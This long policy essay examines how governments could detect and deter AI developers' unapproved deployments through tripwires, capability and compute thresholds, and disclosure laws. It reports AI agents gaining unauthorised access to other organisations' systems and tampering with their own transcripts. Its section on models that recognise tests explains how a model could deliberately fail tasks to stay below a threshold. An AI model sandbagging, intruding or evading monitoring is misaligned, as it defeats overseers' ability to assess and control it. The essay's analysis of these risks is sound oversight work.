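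Companies also fail to report problems because they don't know about them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, reports that the search missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic also took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses.

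An outside request for records helped reveal the January incident by making the company look again. A legal duty to report known incidents would not have revealed it any sooner.

There is much less evidence of deliberate deception by frontier developers. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, but that could easily have been carelessness. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, made a more serious allegation in 2024, saying that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI's chairman replied that an outside review had found that product safety was not the reason the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but that doesn't settle whether her account is accurate.

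Uber's use of Greyball against enforcement officers shows that a technology company can deceive officials systematically. Successful deception leaves little public evidence, so the lack of a known comparable case in AI is only mildly reassuring.

### The incentive to advertise

The main objection to worrying about hidden systems is that AI companies seem unable to keep their progress secret, because an impressive model attracts the investors, customers and talented staff they need. When companies misrepresent their models, they often exaggerate how well they perform. In 2025, for example, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a popular public ranking, where it scored better than the version people could download.

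Evidence from 2026 considerably supports this objection. OpenAI published detailed figures on its research agents, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The article also shows how such figures can be exaggerated when others report them. It says the agents produced more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had measured the agents' working time, not their output.

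Companies have volunteered unflattering information too. Anthropic's risk report described an instance in which unmonitored agents with unrestricted permissions had access to sensitive resources. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose, provided it isn't silently omitting the worst. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR study the agents they used internally in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, beyond the redactions it notes, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions.

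Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company disclosing a dangerous capability. In spring 2026, Anthropic revealed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in software, reportedly including every major operating system and web browser. Rather than release the model generally, the company gave access to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their defences. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that no regulator could have required this restraint and no government could have stopped a general release.

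Anthropic's announcement warned the world, and it probably impressed investors and customers as well. Because it served both safety and the company's interests, we can learn little from it about what a company would do if the two conflicted. The case also shows how much a developer can decide alone. By the time the public heard of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already built the model and chosen who would get time to prepare.

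Leaks are frequent, but they often come too late to help a regulator. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, but the claim became public only in 2023. In early 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. Executives told the staff and the board, but the public didn't learn of the theft until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. By comparison, officials in the earlier illustration had less than two months to detect a deployment in time to reverse it.

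Advertising also doesn't give regulators the information they need to prevent a fait accompli. Companies publicise what a product can do, usually close to when customers can buy it. Regulators need to know months earlier which models a company is using internally and what those models are allowed to do. A company can attract customers without publishing that, and it can brief investors and recruits privately under confidentiality agreements.

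### When hiding pays

A developer has a reason to hide a capability when it would lose more from disclosure than it would gain from the publicity. Expected regulation is one possible source of loss. At present, a company that admits to crossing its own warning threshold mostly risks criticism and extra work. If a government could halt its research at the same threshold, the admission might set the company back by months.

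The developer might not have to lie. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but its best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between its strongest models. METR's doubts about the threshold show how much room for judgement remained. A company that faced a heavy penalty for crossing a line could resolve such doubts in its own favour, or put off the test that would settle them. OpenAI has proposed that all developers should have to track their progress publicly. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being candid, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to exploit uncertainty in these ways.

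The risk of theft gives companies a more respectable reason for secrecy. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can learn from an announcement which company is worth attacking, and reports emerged within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement that unauthorised users had gained access to it. This risk justifies keeping technical details from the public. It is a weaker reason for hiding the model's existence from a few officials with security clearance, although every additional person who knows adds some risk.

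A developer's strongest reason to hide a model may be to protect its lead. Releasing a model earns revenue, but it also lets competitors study the model and use it in their own research. Serving customers also takes computing power that the company could use for experiments. The revenue outweighs these drawbacks as long as models contribute only modestly to research, but that could change once a model can do the work of thousands of researchers. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, initially planned to sell nothing until it had built an AI far more capable than humans, so it had no need to show customers its progress.

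Outsiders might find it hard to tell that a developer had decided to keep its best models to itself. Such a developer would release fewer models and publish less about its research, while its data centres stayed busy. A developer whose latest model had disappointed might look much the same.

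## Tripwires: limits set in advance that trigger a response

A government that discovers an unapproved AI system in time may still decide not to act. A tripwire is meant to settle that decision beforehand, through an arrangement in which crossing a limit triggers a response or makes one hard to avoid. The limit is a red line, and a government can announce one without arranging any way to enforce it.

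### Soldiers as tripwires

A military tripwire is a force meant to draw the country that sent it into the fighting if an attack comes. It is too small to stop the attack or delay it much. During the Cold War, the Western powers kept as many as 12,000 troops in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that the United States could not ignore their deaths without losing its honour and reputation, and that this kept the Soviet Union out. A treaty alone is weaker, because it usually lets each ally decide how much help to give.

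Altman thinks tripwires are often the best policy tool for deterring faits accomplis, and cites West Berlin as a precedent. A state that has to kill soldiers to seize an island runs a much greater risk of a fight. He counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only the one in the Falklands led to war, and no third country ever fired a shot to defend the victim. He therefore sees the absence of Japanese troops from the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, as a serious vulnerability. But he warns that sending troops to a disputed place can itself be a provocation, or even a fait accompli. He adds that an ally's troops may not be enough to deter an attack, and that sending American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

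Other political scientists think tripwires are overrated. They argue that the deaths of a few soldiers may not provoke a response, and that an attacker who expects a response may still go ahead if it can win before help arrives.

Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin turned him down. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, a presence that American officials called a tripwire. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and told Kim that the war should be "quick and speedy", so that the Americans would have no time to recover.

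The United States entered the war within days of the attack that June. Korea shows that deterrence can fail even when a response follows, because the attacker expects to win before the response arrives. It is less clear how much the American withdrawal influenced Stalin. By 1950 he also saw political advantages in a war, which he thought would help him stop China from challenging his leadership of the communist world.

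In their other case, which is hypothetical, the critics argue that a substantial British force stationed in Belgium before 1914 would have deterred Germany. The German plan for a war in the west depended on crossing Belgium quickly, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised it, did write in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army was present. But Britain stationed no troops in Belgium, so the case is not evidence that a small force would have failed.

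They also question the Berlin precedent, because the Soviet records now available contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so there may have been no attack to deter. But the records could also lack a plan because the garrison made an invasion unthinkable.

Schelling's argument also depends on how people react when their soldiers die. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after they suffered casualties in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993.

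Survey experiments have had mixed results. Michael Tomz asked participants about an American president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved of the president more strongly if they had read that 20 Americans died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect among British participants, who read about a prime minister's unfulfilled threat and the deaths of four combat pilots. Both experiments measured disapproval of a leader who backed down, not support for escalation. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire effect more directly, in a series of surveys about troops stationed abroad. Attacks on the troops raised support for escalation only in some scenarios, and then not by much.

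A government planning an AI tripwire therefore shouldn't count on public anger to force it to respond. An AI tripwire also has to reveal that a developer has crossed a line, as well as commit the government to respond. The tripwire in Berlin only had to provide the commitment because, as the strategist Glenn Snyder noted in 1961, nobody needed a tripwire to reveal that Soviet forces had crossed the border.

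### Gray areas in a red line

Challengers often look for a way around a red line. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) argues that a line is especially vulnerable to a fait accompli if it has any of four weaknesses, all kinds of gray area. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, either an ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how much disputed land consists of gray areas, but Altman also finds that seizures in these areas were more likely to succeed without a war.

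One of his case studies is the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49. The Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin without firing on Western troops, so the Western powers could reopen them only by using force first. They flew in supplies instead, which the Soviet Union could stop only by using force first and shooting down the planes.

AI rules can have gray areas too, and a developer could exploit at least four kinds:

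- The limit is arbitrary. A training run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations is hardly more dangerous than one of 0.99 × 10²⁶, so a regulator would struggle to justify a severe penalty for a slight excess.
- The wording is imprecise. If a rule applies to models that "significantly" help someone make a weapon, the developer and the regulator can disagree in good faith about whether a model qualifies.
- The rule is incomplete. A cap on training doesn't stop a developer from getting more out of an existing model by running thousands of copies of it, or by letting each copy work on a problem for longer.
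- Outsiders can't verify compliance, because a developer can keep its training runs and test results private.

Fixing one of these weaknesses can make another worse. Lawmakers can remove imprecision by choosing an exact number, but the number will usually be arbitrary. They can make a rule more complete by covering any method that produces a dangerous result, but then people have to judge what counts as dangerous.

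### The parts of an AI tripwire

An AI tripwire needs a quantity to measure, someone to measure it, a threshold, a response, and a rule about who can waive the response. The European Union's AI Act and California's act measure computing power, while companies' own safety frameworks mostly measure what a model can do. The last column describes the framework Anthropic had until February 2026.

| Part | EU AI Act | California's act | Anthropic's earlier framework |
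|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Operations used in training | Operations used in training, including later modifications | Dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons |
| Who measures it | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | A written description of each ability |
| Response | Duties to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks | Duties to publish reports and, for the largest developers, a safety framework | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
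| Who can waive it | The Commission, if the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk | The legislature, by changing the law | The company |

In all three cases the developer takes the first measurement. Neither law makes a developer stop at the threshold, so both thresholds work more like an alarm than a barrier. The earlier Anthropic framework had the strictest response, but Anthropic, which would bear the cost of that response, could waive it on its own.

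### Computing power as the trigger

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold but under the Californian one.

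If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, the industry would take about 20 months to get from the 10²⁵ threshold to the 10²⁶ threshold. A government that chooses the higher threshold has fewer harmless models to deal with, but it learns about a new level of capability later.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a year in which algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, or about a ninth of California's threshold. The European Commission can partly address this problem because it can change its threshold without a new law and can designate a model that falls below it.

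### Capability as the trigger

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm people worry about. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy, for instance, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A small model that could do this would meet the threshold however little computing power was used to train it.

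But capability is much harder to measure than computing power, and a developer can test it properly only after building the model. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

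Anthropic handled that uncertainty by adopting the stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its model needed them. It is sensible to design a capability tripwire this way, so that the response is triggered unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Requiring someone else to show that the model is above it would delay the response whenever there is doubt, possibly for as long as the science stays unsettled.

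Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend heavily on how the threshold is defined, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Until February 2026, the lower of its two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced both with a single threshold, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company revised the definition again in April and July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

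Suppose that automation doubles the speed of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Overall progress stays at its old pace, so the speed-based test isn't met, even though AI is doing far more of the work. Anthropic considered this kind of case in July and decided it shouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That choice is defensible, but it means that a government relying on the threshold would get no warning until the shortage ended and progress jumped.

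A regulator can combine the two kinds of trigger. It could require a developer that crosses a compute threshold to have its model tested, then use the results to decide which safeguards are needed. The compute threshold can be set low because crossing it triggers only a test.

### Models that recognise tests

A capability threshold also depends on the model performing in tests as it would elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that recognises a test could behave more safely than it normally does, which would mislead anyone testing whether it would deceive or sabotage its users. It could also deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

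A model can stay below a threshold by deliberately failing a small share of the tasks in a test. Suppose the threshold is solving half the tasks. A model that can solve 60 percent of them but fails one in five of those on purpose will score 48 percent. This can happen without anyone at the company being dishonest, and a regulator who repeats the same test will get the same wrong result.

The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers carefully consider whether models have manipulated much of the key evidence, because by then models may be doing much of the risk assessment. Limits on computing power are less exposed, since a model's behaviour in a test doesn't change how many operations went into training it. Testers can also observe a model in ordinary use, where there is less to suggest a test, but by then deployment has begun.

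### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the company reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would have to pause.

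On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards, but turned most of the stronger ones it had planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. In their place it promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, describes the highest security level in its report on protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections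 would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that matters more for the design of tripwires. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause that could badly damage the company and, in his view, do little for the public. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, so the pressure would have grown.

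Critics mainly reply that a promise isn't a commitment if the person who made it can change it at will. One made this argument in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adding that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him. Another wrote that people had chosen their careers partly because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Another commenter objected that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

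The written policy supports Anthropic's position more than its employees' remarks do. Williams and Freund point out that the second version contained a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment had therefore been conditional since 2024. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the commitment was firmer.

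Anthropic changed its planned response before reaching the limit that would have triggered it, much as the United States withdrew most of its troops from Korea before the North attacked. Removing a tripwire early is more honest than ignoring it later, but it would leave a government that had relied on it just as unprotected.

The same policy did work when the company could comply without giving up its position in the race. It pushed Anthropic to develop better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made them so hard to get around without a policy like it. A self-imposed tripwire can therefore get a company to spend money and effort on safety, but is much less likely to make it accept falling behind. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.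 OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model in August 2026 suggests that companies will accept narrower or shorter interruptions.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument and Anthropic can't. Both promises depend on good information about competitors' unreleased models, which is scarce. Neither would apply in a close race between developers with uneven safeguards.

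Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't keep, and they value the new reports. But they note that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and deploys the model anyway would attract much less attention.

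### Making the response close to automatic

Governments often state clearly what they want and leave the consequences vague. Between 1971 and 2000, 74 percent of threats to impose economic sanctions were specific about the demand, but only 47 percent were specific about the sanctions. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, saying only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". A vague threat leaves a leader free to choose a response later, and a tripwire is supposed to remove that freedom.

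The most important feature of an AI tripwire is probably its default, meaning what happens if nobody makes a decision. Suppose three officials share responsibility for a response, and each has a 60 percent chance of favouring it. If the response needs all three to agree, it happens 22 percent of the time (0.6³). If it takes effect automatically unless all three agree to waive it, it happens 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). Real officials influence one another, so the actual gap would be smaller. But in the earlier model, a developer acted first if it thought the chance of reversal was below one half, and changing the default alone could move the chance across that threshold.

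A government could create such a default by attaching an expiry date to something the developer already needs. A contract to supply a government department, for instance, could be suspended automatically unless an independent tester confirms every six months that the developer's models are below a threshold. The developer would have a reason to arrange the test on time, and the government wouldn't have to discover a violation or start a court case.

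Karnofsky's account shows that the person who measures shouldn't be the one who suffers from a bad result. Outside testers are under less pressure if they have their own access to the model and the developer can't replace them with more lenient ones. Similarly, a regulator or a court could grant waivers for a fixed period and publish its reasons, so that a developer can't end the arrangement by rewriting its own policy.

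The government must also be willing to let the response take effect. An automatic shutdown of a product with millions of users would be so disruptive that officials would probably suspend the rule the first time it applied, and they might be right to do so if the measurement was doubtful. A smaller step, such as a 30-day freeze on giving the model new users or permissions, would do far less harm if the alarm was false. It would also stop dependence on the system from growing while officials checked the alarm.

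## Disclosure mandates: shortening the time before a government knows

A tripwire works only if officials learn that a developer has crossed it. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to tell a government or the public about models, risks or incidents. Its main use against a fait accompli is to help officials detect it early, while few people depend on the new system and the developer's move is still easy to reverse.

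How often a developer must report can determine whether officials reverse a deployment. In the earlier illustration, officials reversed the deployment if they learned of it in month 1 but accepted it if they learned in month 3. If reports are due every quarter, a developer can deploy the day after filing one and officials may not find out until month 3, whereas with monthly reports they would find out in time to reverse it.

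A disclosure mandate works best on a company that intends to obey the law but may still deploy something the government would want to stop. A company willing to break the law can omit the deployment from its report, but the mandate makes that concealment illegal. Prosecutors can then act on a missing or false report without first proving that the model is dangerous.

### What each law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their risk assessments in their release reports. Their summaries of assessments covering internal use are confidential and normally due every quarter, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule"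 by informing the state in writing (text in the AI law database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

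The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. But OpenAI could argue that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies most of the definitions and duties in California's SB 53, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California's act has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

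The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A large developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement. The office can also consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask for earlier notice of internal deployment without a new law.

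New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials can use it to reach the company but not to learn what it is training.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. It largely follows the other two acts. Registration starts in 2027, and incident reports are due to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require developers to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until 2028.

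The European Union's AI Act gives officials the earliest notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidance asks companies to estimate the number of operations before a large training run begins, so officials could hear of a model before its training is finished. The state acts contain no comparable duty.

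The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, covers the later stages. Companies that follow it give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report by the time a model goes on the European market. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the theft of weights within five days even if nobody is hurt. Meta declined to sign the code. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish their release reports instead of sending them directly to a regulator.

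But the European duties depend on a company putting its model on the market. A recital, which guides interpretation, suggests that a model doesn't count as on the market if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that used a model only for its own research could argue that it had nothing to report.

The American acts have a different gap. A company without revenue doesn't count as a large developer unless its affiliates earn enough. It wouldn't have to provide a safety framework or internal-use summaries, and the acts' million-dollar fines wouldn't apply to it even if it hid an incident. Safe Superintelligence, which initially planned to put off selling anything, fits this description. Such a developer could fall outside most of the duties in both America and Europe, even though it would be well placed to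 surprise a government.

### When officials would find out

The table lists the duties by stage of model development, including the New York and Illinois duties that have not yet taken effect.

| Stage | California, New York and Illinois | European Union | What can stay unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No notice of a particular run | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach 10²⁵ operations | In the US, that the run is happening; in both, what the model will be able to do |
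| Internal deployment | Confidential risk summaries from large developers, every three months by default | Possibly nothing, if use is purely internal | The start date, the number of copies, and the model's tasks and permissions |
| Release | Public report before or at release | Detailed report to the AI Office under the code | Redacted details, and any stronger model still inside the company |
| Incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days under the code | Incidents that the developer hasn't found or doesn't think qualify |

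Disclosure mandates are weakest on internal deployment. The states require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer doesn't have to announce that it has started using a new model. An assessment may mention the model, but the acts don't specify which facts it must contain. Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory frameworks either cover AI research inside companies inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report.

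Proposed indicators include the share of research contributions that AI systems make, the pace of improvement in algorithms, and how spending is divided between people and computing power. Companies would also describe how they decide to expand a system's internal use. Regular reports of these figures would let officials compare developers and notice sudden changes.

Developers could also report on a system before they start using it internally. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a document on a system's abilities and safeguards before deploying it internally, and share critical information with selected officials. They suggest that a government could offer access to energy and better security in return. In the earlier model, these benefits would make asking permission more attractive, as long as they went only to developers that reported on time.

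### What a breach costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue. New York and Illinois allow fines of $3 million for a repeated violation, which equals about 23 minutes.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final RAISE Act as less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025. That version allowed a $10 million fine for a first violation, but even this would equal only 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The fine for failing to register in New York or Illinois is $1,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in about half a second.

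A company that withheld four quarterly summaries in New York could owe $10 million in fines if a court counted each as a separate violation. The caps also matter more to smaller companies. A $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

The more important comparison is between the fine and what a company gains by staying silent. Suppose Anthropic expected an incident report to force it to suspend its services for one day. It would lose $185 million in revenue, although less in profit. A fine of $1 million wouldn't outweigh that loss even if the company were certain to be caught. Harm to its reputation might outweigh it, and so might lawsuits from investors and customers who had relied on a false report.

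The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a large company, the maximum is about eleven days of that year's revenue. It is a smaller share of current revenue for a fast-growing company. If revenue had grown tenfold since then, the maximum would be about one day of current revenue, still roughly 200 times California's eight minutes.

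An early dispute over SB 53 shows that proving a breach can also be difficult. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as "high" under its own safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place.

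OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with the capacity to work autonomously for long periods. It didn't believe this model had that capacity.

Disclosure helped outsiders check OpenAI, since The Midas Project could make its accusation because the company had published both its framework and its findings about the model. But only California's attorney general can sue for the fine, and the case would depend on the meaning of a document OpenAI wrote. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

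### Volkswagen and the limits of mandated tests

A company can pass every required test and still conceal how its product behaves outside the test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road.

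Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator kept testing.

Two further pressures led Volkswagen to formally admit the deception in September 2015. Regulators refused to certify its 2016 models until it explained the results, and in August an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told California officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. The deception had lasted about six years and involved roughly 11 million cars worldwide.

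Volkswagen's fines and other costs from its emissions scandal eventually exceeded €30 billion. The possibility of such a severe penalty didn't deter the company, probably in part because managers expected to escape detection or pay much less. When shareholders sued, Volkswagen said in its defence that the largest comparable American fine before the scandal had been $100 million.

In one respect, an AI developer could mislead regulators more easily than Volkswagen did, because the three state acts let developers choose their own tests, while Volkswagen had to defeat one designed by the government. A company could select tests that its model does well on, or run them on a version with safeguards that the internal version lacks. To detect this, someone would have to examine the model in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with Volkswagen's cars, for instance by reviewing a sample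 of internal logs.

### Employees and auditors as checks

Employees may know that a report is false long before an outsider could. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who handle critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a substantial danger of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that existing California law protects all employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has hidden an incident is therefore protected when reporting it to the authorities.

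These protections have serious gaps. They don't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, or outside evaluation firms. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. An employee can also sue, and once retaliation appears likely, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it had other reasons for its decision.

New York's act contains no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. This omission matters less because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of danger to public health, even when no law has been broken. Illinois follows California closely.

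The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each informed employee had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting a hidden deployment in time. The chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent with 20 employees and 23 percent with five, though real employees influence one another. In the earlier model, a 50 percent chance of reversal was enough to deter, so a company might escape deterrence by sharing a secret with fewer people. This could become easier as AI takes over work that once required large teams.

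Rewards could make people more willing to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $1 million fine would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for risking a career and valuable shares in an AI company. Larger fines would therefore encourage whistleblowing as well as deter companies directly.

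Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met its other reporting duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and must assess the developer's internal controls.

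The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. It must publish a redacted report within 30 days, and the act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy. If an auditor found a serious problem, the state might not be able to see the details.

The audit also checks compliance and doesn't require the auditor to test the model. Such an auditor might have confirmed that Volkswagen had performed every required emissions test without finding the software that cheated on them. An annual audit may also come too late. In the earlier illustration, officials had to detect a deployment within two months. If an internal deployment began at a random point in the year, an annual audit would have only a one-in-six chance of happening in that time.

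Permanent inspectors would inform a government faster. Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. Scher is writing about an international ban on some AI research, but both ideas could also help verify reports about internal deployment. More people would have to take part in a lie, and each would be personally exposed if the lie were discovered.

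### Objections and replies

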